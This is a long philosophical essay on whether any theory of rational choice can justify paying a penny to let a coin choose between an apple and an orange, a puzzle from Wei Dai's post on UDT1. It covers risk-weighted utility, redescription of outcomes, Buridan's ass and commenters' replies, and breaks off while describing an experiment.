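One of Dai's readers quoted Wikipedia's remark that independence is the axiom most often discarded. Another replied that the theories that discard it only describe how people are irrational, but at least one is meant as a theory of rational choice. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory without independence, and she treats decision theories as accounts of what it takes for a rational agent's means to fit its ends. Still, her theory and the other well-known alternatives don't support the fruit agent's choice, because an agent following any of them would also refuse the third option.

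Take rank-dependent utility first. According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015), economists wanted a theory that could accommodate people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The theory puts outcomes in order from worst to best and gives each a weight that depends on its place in the order as well as its probability. With the weights that *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) sets out, the value of a gamble is

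V = Σ [h(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − h(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] × u(xᵢ),

where h never decreases and runs from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1. If h(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

With an apple worth 10, an orange worth 8 and a fair coin, the formula becomes h(½) × 8 + [1 − h(½)] × 10. A pessimist with h(½) = 0.75 values the coin-determined fruit at 8.5, and an optimist with h(½) = 0.25 values it at 9.5. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the result is still an average of 8 and 10 and can't exceed the value of the free apple.

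Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give the formula, which for two outcomes is

REU = u(worse) + r(probability of the better) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which gives less weight to possible improvements than expected utility does. The coin-determined fruit then scores 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.5. Since r can't exceed 1, no choice of r can raise the score above 10.

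More extreme attitudes to risk don't make the third option worth choosing either. Easwaran has extended Buchak's rule to include maximin and maximax preferences, which give priority to the worst or the best possible outcome, while still satisfying stochastic dominance. That condition favours one option over another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. The free apple is better than both the third option's worst outcome, an orange less a penny, and its best, an apple less a penny.

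Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, consider agents who have a set of probability functions instead of one. Such an agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of these functions. Dai never said that his coin was fair, so suppose the agent thinks the probability of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The third option's expected utility is lowest at 0.3, where it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 before subtracting the penny. The apple's expected utility is 10 under every function.

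Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two acts finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either. The mixture is better only when it provides a hedge, so the axiom gives someone who likes apples and oranges equally no reason to prefer the third option and let a coin decide. Mixing the two opaque boxes does provide a hedge. Each box scores 8.6 for this agent, but if it used a fair coin of its own to choose between them, it would have an even chance of each fruit whichever way Dai's coin had landed, and would score 9 under every probability function.

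Sure fruits are worth the same under every function, so mixing them hedges against nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler also keep a restricted form of independence, called certainty-independence, which applies when the agent mixes acts with a constant one. A mixture of two equally good sure fruits is therefore worth exactly as much as either one.

Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, bring these theories under one formula for acts with two possible outcomes:

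V = u(x) × ρ(A) + u(y) × [1 − ρ(A)].

Here x is the better outcome, A is the event that produces it, and ρ(A) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the agent's willingness to bet on A. Unlike probabilities, the values of ρ for heads and tails need not add up to 1, and in the last example both are 0.3. If ρ(A) is strictly between 0 and 1, the act ranks below the better outcome and above the worse one. The coin-determined fruit can never rank above both fruits, even before the agent pays for it.

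*Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility* (2025) relaxes uncertainty aversion but keeps certainty-independence and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that an act at least as good as another in every state is also at least as good overall. The two conditions are enough to rule out the third option. By monotonicity, the third option is no better than paying a penny for whichever fruit you prefer, and you can have that fruit for free.

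### The comparison with Allais

Thoma and Weisberg use another version of Allais's problem to show what Buchak's theory adds. They assign utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and take r(p) = p²:

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
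| C: 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| D: 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

The risk-weighted agent chooses A over B and C over D, the pattern that expected utility can't accommodate. But neither A nor B dominates the other, because B could leave you with more than A or with less. Reasonable people can disagree about how much a small risk of ending up with nothing should count. In the fruit problem, a free option is better in both worlds, so attitudes to risk are irrelevant. The person who chooses A also gives up expected utility to get a guarantee, while the fruit agent does the opposite, paying to exchange a guaranteed fruit for one that depends on a coin.

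Thoma and Weisberg doubt that Buchak's theory accounts for Allais's case. The theory applies to final outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on anything further, but a million dollars isn't a final outcome because your life could still go well or badly. When they replace each prize with a bell-shaped spread of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same agent prefers B to A, by about 0.900 to 0.887, and still prefers C to D.

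Uncertainty about the fruit's quality could cause a similar complication. Suppose an apple is certain to be worth 1.41, while an orange is equally likely to be sour and worth 0 or perfect and worth 2. A risk-seeking agent with r(p) = √p scores each at about 1.41, but scores an even chance of one or the other at about 1.52, so it would pay a penny to let a coin decide. Dai's stipulation that the universe ends after you eat rules out later consequences, but we must also assume that you know how good each fruit will be.

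In these theories, what happens in one world can affect how much another world counts, but only through how good the outcomes are. If an apple and an orange are equally good, (apple, orange) therefore has the same value as (apple, apple). *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists three possible responses to the Allais paradox: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the choice. Buchak takes the first. Someone defending the third button could also take it, but would have to reject much more of expected utility theory than she does.

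## The redescription view: expected utility can make the same choice

An agent that wants to press the third button can keep expected utility theory if it describes its options differently. The commenter thomblake raised this possibility under Dai's post. He couldn't see where UDT1 allows a choice that expected utility does not, and he asked whether expected utility theory usually keeps "states of the world" out of the utility function.

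The expected utility formula multiplies the utility of each outcome by a probability but doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome, so an outcome can include facts about the coin and the other world. State-dependent utility is one way to include the coin, but an agent whose tastes depend only on how the coin landed still has no reason to pay for both kinds of opaque box. To justify paying for both, the utility function must also cover what happens in the other world.

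### Adding the other world to the outcome

Suppose we describe each outcome by the fruit you eat and the fruit you would have eaten if the coin had landed the other way:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First button | apple, where the other world has an apple | apple, where the other world has an apple |
| Second button | orange, where the other world has an orange | orange, where the other world has an orange |
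| Third button | apple, where the other world has an orange, less a penny | orange, where the other world has an apple, less a penny |

Let a fruit be worth 6 if the other world has the same kind and 10 if it has a different kind, and let a penny be worth 0.01. If p is the probability of heads, either free fruit scores 6p + 6(1 − p) = 6. The third button scores 10p + 10(1 − p) − 0.01 = 9.99. UDT1 gave the same values. The opposite opaque box also scores 9.99, so this agent would pay for either one.

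The earlier arguments against the third button no longer apply. The argument from independence relied on pairs such as (apple, apple) and (orange, apple), which both give an apple under tails. Under the new description those two apples are different outcomes, because the heads world has an apple in one case and an orange in the other, so the pairs have no common outcome for the agent to ignore. Statewise dominance now favours the third button, which is worth 9.99 in each world, while the free fruits are worth 6.

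### The whole vector as the outcome

A simpler way to reach the same result is to treat the whole vector as a single outcome. UDT1 already does this. Its formula is an expected-utility sum in which the outputs are the acts, the vectors are the outcomes to which U assigns values, and the mathematical intuition M supplies the probabilities. With the three buttons there is no uncertainty, even about mathematics, because each button leads to one vector for certain. Expected utility theory then requires only that the agent rank the vectors consistently and choose the best one available.

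The theory rules out more choices when the agent is unsure about mathematics. Suppose another button costs a penny and gives an apple if the billionth decimal digit of π is even and an orange if it is odd. The agent hasn't worked out the digit and thinks even and odd equally likely. The digit is the same in P1 and P2, so the button leads either to (apple, apple) or to (orange, orange), each with probability 1/2. It scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.01 = 5.99, so the agent should take a free fruit instead, even though it would pay to have its fruit decided by a coin flip. The averaging proof that ruled out the third button for an ordinary agent applies to UDT1 here, with vectors in place of fruits.

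Given the same M and U, an expected-utility maximiser that values vectors will choose whatever UDT1 chooses. Dai's claim that no probability function and utility function could favour the third box is therefore false in general. It needs to be restricted to utility functions that value one world at a time and value each fruit the same in both worlds.

### What happens to the coin's probability

A drawback of the redescription is that the coin's probability no longer affects the choice, because p cancels out in the sum for the third button. An agent certain that the coin landed heads would still pay a penny for an apple when it could have one for free, because only the apple it pays for comes with an orange in the tails world.

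We could make p matter by letting the contrast be worth more in one world than in the other, but the agent's choices still wouldn't reveal p. Suppose the third button's fruit is worth 12 under heads and 8 under tails, and the agent thinks the coin is fair. The vector (apple, orange) scores 10 before counting the penny. It also scores 10 for an agent that gives heads a probability of 3/4 and values the fruit at 11 under heads and 7 under tails. The same adjustment is possible for every other vector, and Dai can offer only whole vectors, so both agents would make the same choices.

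Savage's test, which compares winning a prize on heads with winning it on tails, doesn't help either. If the prize is "an apple, where the other world has an orange", then a bet that awards it on heads must also put an orange in the tails world, so it can't leave the tails outcome unchanged. Savage's theory also requires preferences over acts that give the same outcome in every state. No button could give this prize in both worlds, because each world would have to contain an apple while the other contained an orange.

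A defender of expected utility can thus reproduce the choice, but only by giving up the usual way of inferring the agent's beliefs about the coin from its choices of fruit. This is close to Dai's claim that the person who takes the third box has no belief about which world program is real. Bets in pennies might still reveal such a belief, as they might for the UDT1 agent. But thomblake can be right about the choice without having answered Dai's point about beliefs and values.

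### What belongs in an outcome

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, denies that "an apple" is the default description and the longer one a trick, although the word "redescription" suggests this. He thinks economists and philosophers mean different things by "utility". Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they often define utility over material goods, regardless of how a person gets them. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue one's goals given one's information, so they need utility to cover everything the agent ultimately cares about.

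The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage's own theory early on, according to Schwarz's *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*. He pointed out to Savage that $100 may be worth much more or less to a man depending on whether his wife survives a dangerous operation, so the money alone poorly describes what he stands to get. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids the problem by assigning both probabilities and values to ways the whole world might be.

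However, a complete description of the heads world might still leave out the orange under tails. The wife's death happens in the same world as the $100, while the orange is part of what would have happened in a different one. *Counterfactual desirability* extends Jeffrey's theory to such cases. What could have happened often affects how desirable an actual event is, so the paper adds facts about what would have happened under other conditions to the things an agent can value. Preferences that depend on those facts can still maximise desirability, Jeffrey's counterpart to expected utility. One of the main applications is Allais's chooser, who finds leaving with nothing worse if a sure prize was available.

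### The mother's coin

Philosophers and economists had been arguing about a choice with the same structure for decades before Dai described his boxes. The debate goes back to Diamond's (1967) *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi had assumed that society's preferences, like each person's, should satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose that two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, and that giving it to either would be equally good. The axioms then imply that holding a lottery is as good as giving it directly to one of them. Diamond objected that the lottery is better because it gives both people a fair chance.

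The best-known version is about a mother, and comes from Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. She has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to her daughter | daughter | daughter |
| Give it to her son | son | son |
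| Toss the coin | daughter | son |

Replacing the daughter with an apple and the son with an orange gives Dai's table without the penny. If an outcome records only who gets the treat, the mother violates independence. If she would pay a penny to use the coin, she also violates statewise dominance, because she could have had an equally good result for free whichever way the coin lands. Yet hardly anyone would call her irrational. Her case helps Dai, because the alternatives to expected utility that rule out pressing the third button would also rule out paying her penny.

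John Broome, a philosopher and economist, defended expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. A daughter who gets the treat by winning a fair draw is in a different situation from one whose mother simply picked her, and the brother who goes without is also in a different situation. If giving either child the treat outright is worth 6 and having either child win it fairly is worth 10, tossing the coin has an expected utility of 10, so the mother maximises expected utility by tossing it. The redescribed fruit problem uses the same numbers.

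The mother cares about the coin's probabilities, though, because they are part of what makes a draw fair. A coin that came up for the daughter ninety-nine times in a hundred wouldn't satisfy her, since it would give her son almost no chance. The fruit agent, with the utilities given above, values (apple, orange) just as highly when the coin is heavily biased, because it only wants each fruit to appear in one of the worlds on its list.

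### If every difference counts

Once we allow outcomes to differ in this way, it is hard to see what expected utility theory forbids. Richard Kennaway made a similar complaint in the thread under Dai's post, where readers were arguing about whether a thermostat has a utility function. When another reader claimed that any computable agent can be modelled as maximising utility, Kennaway replied that this is trivially easy for anything that acts, because you can give a utility of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. The other reader answered that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology, and still useful. But you can use the theorem to work out the length of a side you haven't measured, while you need to know what the agent does before you can write down Kennaway's utility function.

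We could use this recipe to defend someone who presses the third button, by giving that press a utility of 1. We could equally use it to defend someone who pays two pennies for the same fruit when the third button costs one penny.

Broome worried that redescription would empty even the simplest conditions on preference of their content. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) sets out Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. Maurice can explain, however, that staying home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these are two different outcomes, the circle disappears, because he can rank staying home instead of Rome first,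 then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying home instead of mountaineering last. If we may always split an outcome like this, nobody can ever violate transitivity.

A similar defence of Allais's chooser treats winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as different prizes. The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, with this flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote him and add that such a defence protects an axiom only by making it inapplicable. They would want the axiom, together with the agent's other preferences and the new description, to imply the puzzling choice. The redescribed fruit problem does poorly by that standard. The sure-thing principle is safe because the pairs it applied to no longer share an outcome, and it gives no support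 to the third button.

Treating vectors as outcomes leaves the theory less empty than Kennaway's recipe would. Dai could build boxes for all four combinations of fruit and offer them two at a time. An agent would still violate transitivity if it preferred (apple, orange) to (apple, apple), (apple, apple) to (orange, orange), and (orange, orange) to (apple, orange). The π button would also still be a mistake. But keeping these limits requires a reason for redescription to stop at vectors. An agent that wanted the π button could say that an apple is a different outcome when, for all it knew, the digit might have been odd. Dai's formalism excludes this, since U applies only to runs of programs and no program's correct run gives π a different digit. But that is only how he built UDT1, and it gives no reason why a rational agent couldn't care about what the digit might have been.

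### Broome's test and the other world's orange

Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also suggested that we could instead draw distinctions freely but require the agent to be indifferent wherever nothing justifies a preference. Both proposals give the same result for the third button. If there is no good reason to care what the other world contains, an apple must be worth the same whether that world has an apple or an orange, so the third button is again worth no more than the better fruit minus a penny.

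Schwarz rejects tests of this kind. Suppose someone prefers one outcome to another although reason requires her to be indifferent between them. She would choose the one she prefers and would pay to get it. Broome's test implies that she fails to maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks she pursues her goal perfectly well and that the goal itself is faulty. He accepts the consequence that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, because there could always be an agent who wants only to behave that way. If he is right, the fruit agent has an odd taste but makes no mistake in acting on it.

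Others would ask what the agent actually cares about. James Dreier would put the question to Maurice directly, and would count his preferences as irrational if he hadn't noticed they were circular. Baccelli and Mongin think a rule based on the agent's actual preferences is the best of the proposals, but note that it may be hard to apply because people can't always say how they distinguish outcomes. Dai's agent passes this test easily, because Dai stipulated that it prefers (apple, orange) to the uniform pairs, but a person who paid the penny out of confusion would fail.

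Whichever way Broome's test comes out, the example doesn't give us a rational choice that expected utility theory forbids. If it is rational to care about the other world's orange, the outcomes differ and an expected-utility maximiser can press the third button. If it isn't, pressing the third button is a mistake, and UDT1 only adds the ability to make that mistake. Dai could reply that he never needed such a choice, since he introduced the fruit to show that an agent might have preferences without empirical beliefs. In the same thread he asked Vladimir Nesov whether a person could rationally choose the third box, and why, so he was treating that as an open question.

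Whether the orange passes depends partly on what "rational" means in the test, and Baccelli and Mongin note that Broome's wording is ambiguous. If a preference is rational whenever it fits the agent's other attitudes, a taste for different fruit in different worlds passes. If the taste itself needs a justification, the agent has to say what is good about the difference. The mother can do this, because her son has gone without a treat and it matters to him that he had a fair chance of getting it. In the fruit problem nobody goes without, and the universe ends before anyone could think about what else might have happened.

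The fruit agent might value variety itself. A commenter on *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* recalled an example that the philosopher Adam Elga gave in a seminar. It assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch. You might prefer being an astronaut to being a philosopher, but like best to be an astronaut on one branch and a philosopher on another. The commenter expected David Wallace, who defends the interpretation, to answer that this desire is incoherent because no physical process would satisfy it. That answer wouldn't work against the fruit agent, because pressing the third button gives it the pair it wants.

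The commenter also considered the broader answer that we care only about what actually happens, but admitted that this might be a strong assumption. The mother's case suggests that it is too strong, at least if her son's lost chance is about what could have happened to him. So the fact that nobody eats the other world's orange isn't enough reason to dismiss it. But on Elga's branches somebody lives each life, so the variety exists. With an ordinary coin and only one real world, there is only one piece of fruit, and an agent that would give something up for an orange to have been possible still needs a reason to want that.

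## What changes if the buttons really cannot be told apart

So far, the agent has known what each button does. Dai takes "identical" to mean only that the buttons look and feel the same, so the agent can base its choice only on the fruit and the penny.

"Identical" could also mean that the agent can't tell which button is which. Dai explains what the three buttons do, but they have no labels, and neither their appearance nor their position shows which one does what. UDT1 has no advantage in this version, because it doesn't help an agent find the button it wants among three that seem exactly alike.

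### Why the unlabelled buttons tie

Suppose you think every arrangement of the buttons is equally likely. Whichever one you press, you have a 1/3 chance of a free apple, a 1/3 chance of a free orange, and a 1/3 chance of paying a penny for the coin-determined fruit. If those results are worth v1, v2 and v3 to you, each button is worth

(v1 + v2 + v3)/3.

The formula is the same for all three buttons, so it doesn't matter which result you like best, or by how much. Neither state-dependent tastes nor a richer description of the outcomes can break the tie.

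The table compares two agents from earlier examples. One maximises expected utility, values an apple at 10, an orange at 8 and a penny at 0.01, and thinks the coin is fair. The other is the UDT1 fruit agent, which values getting the same fruit in both worlds at 6 and getting different fruits at 10.

| | Expected-utility agent | UDT1 fruit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Button labelled "apple" | 10 | 6 |
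| Button labelled "orange" | 8 | 6 |
| Button labelled "third option" | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Any unlabelled button | 8.997 | 7.33 |

If the buttons have no labels, each agent is indifferent between all three. With labels, the expected-utility agent takes the free apple and the fruit agent pays the penny. The expected-utility agent would pay up to about 1.00 for the labels, and the fruit agent up to about 2.66.

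Dai described his agent's preferences over two world programs, but the figure of 7.33 covers twelve possible worlds, because three buttons can be arranged in six ways and the coin can land two ways. S receives the same input in all twelve, so it presses the same button in each, say the left one. The calculation assumes that the agent compares heads with tails within each arrangement and gives the six arrangements equal weight. In UDT1 those weights are part of the utility function U. If Dai had arranged the buttons according to digits of π that the agent hadn't worked out, the uncertainty would be mathematical, and the mathematical intuition M would supply probabilities in place of those weights, but the total would be the same.

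The agent might instead want variety anywhere on its list of worlds, whether the coin or the arrangement produces it. Every unlabelled button satisfies that wish, because each gives an apple in some worlds and an orange in others. The buttons still tie, at about 9.997 each. This is slightly more than the 9.99 for the labelled third option, because the agent now loses the penny in only a third of the worlds. This agent could even do without the third option. If Dai offered it just two unlabelled buttons, one for an apple and one for an orange, pressing either would give it the mixture for free.

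A hidden charge doesn't separate the buttons. Suppose Dai adds a penny to the price of one of them without revealing which. Each button now costs a third of a penny more on average, so the scores in the bottom row fall by about 0.003 and remain equal. If he instead picked a button at random and openly added the penny to its price, both agents would avoid it, and the other two would still tie.

These results depend on giving the arrangements equal weight, which neither theory requires. Someone who suspects that Dai put the apple on the left has a reason to treat the left-hand button differently. So does a UDT1 agent whose utility function gives more weight to worlds with the apple on the left. But this affects both theories in the same way, so the literal reading of "identical" can't support Dai's claim.

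### Buttons in different places

The commenter timtyler objected that the buttons would probably not be absolutely identical, because they would be in different positions. An expected-utility maximiser might prefer the right-most one, he wrote, since real-world utility functions "can literally prefer anything you can specify". Suppose the third option is the right-most button, and pressing it is worth an extra 0.02 to you. If an apple and an orange are each worth 10, the third option scores 9.99 + 0.02 = 10.01, so expected utility favours paying the penny. If the apple is worth 10 and the orange 8, the bonus would have to be more than 1.01 for the third option to score highest.

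Another commenter, AdeleneDawner, offered herself as a real example. When she doesn't otherwise care, she picks the third option, or one connected with the number three, preferably through a power of three. She said she would be fairly likely to pay a penny for the third box or button if she didn't care very much about apples versus oranges. She also knew two people who felt similarly about the number eight.

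Both examples count against Dai's claim as worded, which covered every possible utility function. But he had already explained that the problem was meant to be about preferences for apples and oranges, and these agents care about something else. Rearranging the buttons shows the difference. If Dai moves the third option to the left and puts the free apple on the right, the agent that likes the right-most button takes the apple, while the fruit agent still pays for the third option.

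UDT1 can represent a taste for the right-hand side just as easily, so the taste doesn't produce a choice that only one of the theories allows. And if a utility function may reward any feature of an act, the triviality problem that Kennaway raised returns.

Position does matter in one respect, because the agent must be able to tell the buttons apart well enough for S to return something like "left" or "right". Otherwise it would have a single option, "press a button", and no choice to make. But being able to tell two things apart isn't a reason to prefer one. Champagne (2015) similarly argues in *Don't Be an Ass* that adding a trace of matter to an option doesn't automatically change its utility.

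### Buridan's ass

Champagne's title refers to Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to either. The donkey is named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although he never discussed it. The Persian scholar al-Ghazali had earlier imagined a man who wants two equally good dates but can take only one. He thought the man would surely take one, so people must have a power to differentiate between similar things. Leibniz thought nobody can choose between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must have some reason. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit quotes Leibniz's remark in *Opting* when discussing a bowl of seemingly identical candies from which you may take only one.

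*Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass* states the problem as three conditions. The agent can have only one of two options, prefers neither to the other, and would rather have one of them than none. The unlabelled buttons fit this description, except that there are three options. The agent still has a reason to press a button, because pressing nothing is worse. If going without fruit is worth 0, the expected-utility agent compares 0 for pressing nothing with 8.997 for pressing a button. Under both theories, the agent should press a button, but neither theory determines which one.

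Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking" in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. People pick when their preferences between the options are symmetrical, and choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes three cases in which they thought picking was rational. Cans of pickles on a supermarket shelf may be so similar that you would be no better off with a different one. If one of two identical-looking doors hides a treasure, it matters greatly which you open, but you can do no better than open one at random. Someone booking a hotel could compare the alternatives in detail, but may reasonably save the effort and pick one.

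The unlabelled buttons are like the doors. The expected-utility agent cares whether it gets an apple or an orange, but it has no reason to think any particular button will give it the apple.

Champagne rejects the assumption that a theory of rational choice must always give a single verdict. He also criticises attempts to save that assumption by finding some tiny difference between the options. If an experimenter tells a shopper that the can of soup she is about to take is slightly lighter than the next one, the experimenter has changed the decision they were supposed to explain. By this standard, a theory succeeds if it identifies the tied options and ranks them above doing nothing.

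An algorithm has to produce an output, so it needs a rule for breaking ties. Dai's S returns the output with the highest total, but this doesn't determine an answer when three outputs tie. Its designer could add a rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Any such rule would work here, and adding one to an expected-utility maximiser would be just as easy.

It is less clear what happens when a person picks. According to *The Concept of Picking*, when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The social theorist Jon Elster proposed that something like the visual prominence of one option might explain the result, but Champagne thinks that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. His objection seems too strong, since a glint of light on one button might draw someone's hand to it without making the button worth more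 to them.

### Paying to break a tie

People also adopt habits for dealing with ties, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, Pettigrew explains why such habits are a problem for economists who infer preferences from behaviour. The shopper doesn't prefer left-hand cans, and adopted the habit because the cans seemed equally good.

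Dai's penny helps separate a habit from a preference. Someone who cares about money and takes the left-hand can only to break ties will stop when that can costs a penny more. AdeleneDawner's liking for the number three sounds like such a habit, since she says it applies where she doesn't otherwise care. But if she would pay a penny to follow it, she has at least a slight preference. The fruit agent is also acting on a preference when it pays for the third option rather than take either free fruit.

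Suppose, on Dai's reading, that you maximise expected utility and like apples and oranges equally. The two free buttons are then tied, and the third is a penny worse than either, so it isn't one of the options you should be picking from. You might still want to pay the penny to have Dai's coin toss settle the choice. Ullmann-Margalit and Cass Sunstein, whose work Pettigrew also describes, include delegation among the ways people avoid making difficult decisions themselves. If you find picking unpleasant enough, the relief could be worth a penny. But expected utility theory can count that relief as part of the outcome, and you could get the same relief by tossing the penny yourself and keeping it.

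You might also hesitate because you can't compare an apple with an orange. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases, in which the agent has reasons for several options but weighing them doesn't settle the choice. To tell such a case from an exact tie, you can add a penny to the apple. If you were indifferent before, you should now take the apple, but if you couldn't compare the fruits, you might still be unsure.

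This kind of uncertainty can make the third option look acceptable. Suppose you can't decide whether an apple is worth 10 and an orange 8, or the reverse. If the coin is fair, the third option scores 8.99 either way. It beats the orange on one set of values and the apple on the other, so neither free fruit is definitely better. A rule that permits any option unless you definitely prefer another would let you pay the penny. But if you can toss your own coin to choose between the free fruits, that is better, because it scores 9 on both sets of values. The exception comes from giving up completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options, and doesn't depend on UDT1.

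Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser extended their distinction to values, and Champagne quotes their conclusion that, if people can be said to select their values at all, they can only pick them. On that view, the fruit agent has a reason to choose the third option, but nobody could have had a reason to choose the taste behind it. Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make their most important decisions without reasons, but she denies that their deepest values are beyond rational criticism. People become disillusioned with an ideology, for example, when they see where it has led. If she is right, we can ask whether a taste that leads someone to pay for fruit they could have had for free is worth keeping.

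## Whether anyone has reason to want the coin-determined fruit

Commenters under Dai's post also looked for an ordinary reason to choose the third box. timtyler, the first to suggest one, pointed out that an expected-utility maximiser can want a varied diet. Its utility function can make a fruit's value depend on what it ate most recently, so it never settles on apples or oranges alone.

Suppose you will eat one fruit today and one tomorrow. A fruit is worth 10, or 6 if you ate the same kind the day before, and a penny is worth 0.01. If Dai flips a new coin each day, the choices compare as follows:

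| Choice | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free apple both days | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Free orange both days | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Third box both days | 9.99 | 7.99 | 17.98 |
| Free apple, then free orange | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The third box does beat eating the same fruit twice. But another commenter, pengvado, replied that a planned sequence guarantees variety, which a random one doesn't. He thought randomising was the best way to get variety only in odd situations, such as choosing under amnesia or coordinating with others without communicating.

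timtyler answered that a random diet might not be perfect but was probably the best on offer. RobinZ then suggested flipping your own penny to choose between the free boxes. He saw no reason for a completely rational agent to take the third box, and he even took Dai to be exposing a fault in UDT1, until timtyler reminded him that Dai had invented the theory.

To rule out both the planned sequence and the penny, timtyler imagined that you choose only once and get the same box on every later occasion. You can no longer alternate, and flipping your penny before you choose would only decide which fruit you eat on both days. The third box is then the best choice, at 17.98, but only if Dai flips again each day. If he uses the coin he has already flipped for both days, the third box gives you the same fruit twice and scores 15.98.

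pengvado accepted that an expected-utility maximiser could choose the third box here, but he pointed out that it is no longer a random mixture of the other two. A mixture would give you two apples or two oranges, whereas the third box can give you an apple and then an orange, which neither free box can. What an expected-utility maximiser never does, he said, is prefer "one coin-flip in place of one decision".

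The varied diet is therefore not a counterexample to independence. Like the console and its game, the two days belong to the same world, so the value of tomorrow's orange can depend on today's apple.

### If the universe ends after the fruit

Vladimir Nesov thought that people's preferences look independent mainly because people can't trace all the ways events interact. While arguing with him, Dai added the stipulation that the universe ends after you eat, which leaves no later interactions to trace.

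The stipulation doesn't cover the time between pressing the button and finishing the fruit, so you might still enjoy the suspense of not knowing which fruit is coming. If apples and oranges are each worth 10 to you and the suspense is worth 0.5, the third button scores 10.49. But as with the relief of not having to choose, expected utility theory can count suspense as part of the outcome, and you could get it for free by closing your eyes and flipping your own penny to choose the fruit.

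### Whose coin it is

Flipping your own penny removes the reason to pay, unless you care about Dai's coin in particular. Suppose you take the free apple if your penny lands heads and the free orange if it lands tails:

| | Your penny lands heads | Your penny lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's coin landed heads | apple | orange |
| Dai's coin landed tails | apple | orange |

An agent that only wants both fruits to appear somewhere on its list of worlds gets that for free, as it would from two unlabelled buttons. But the UDT1 fruit agent might want the fruit to vary with Dai's coin. If you flip your own penny, the fruit is the same whether Dai's coin landed heads or tails, so this agent scores the free flip at 6 and the third button at 9.99. It would pay for the third button, but it is hard to see why anyone would care which coin determined the fruit.

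You can't flip Dai's coin again, which is one practical reason to use it instead of your penny. But if you expect to keep flipping the penny until it gives you the apple, you already prefer the apple and should take it.

Even when the flip is free, strictly preferring it to each fruit violates independence. Suppose you like apples at least as much as oranges. Getting an apple for certain is the same as getting an apple on heads and an apple on tails. Replacing the apple on tails with an orange gives you the coin flip. By independence, this replacement can't make the option better, so the flip is at best as good as the certain apple. If you like oranges at least as much as apples, the same argument works with the fruits swapped.

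State-dependent tastes don't help someone who doesn't care which face of the penny means the apple. That person prefers both (apple, orange) and (orange, apple) to getting either fruit for certain, and so fails the two-box test. RobinZ's suggestion saves the penny, but it doesn't give an expected-utility maximiser a reason to prefer flipping to choosing.

### Experiments with coin flips

Yet some people do pay for a coin flip. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, offered 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles a choice much like Dai's. The students chose between lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. They saw ten pairs of lotteries four times each, with other questions in between. On one of those four occasions, they could pay a token to have a computer flip a fair coin between the two lotteries. The experimenters paid for only one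 randomly chosen round of the repeated questions, so nobody could build up a varied collection of winnings.

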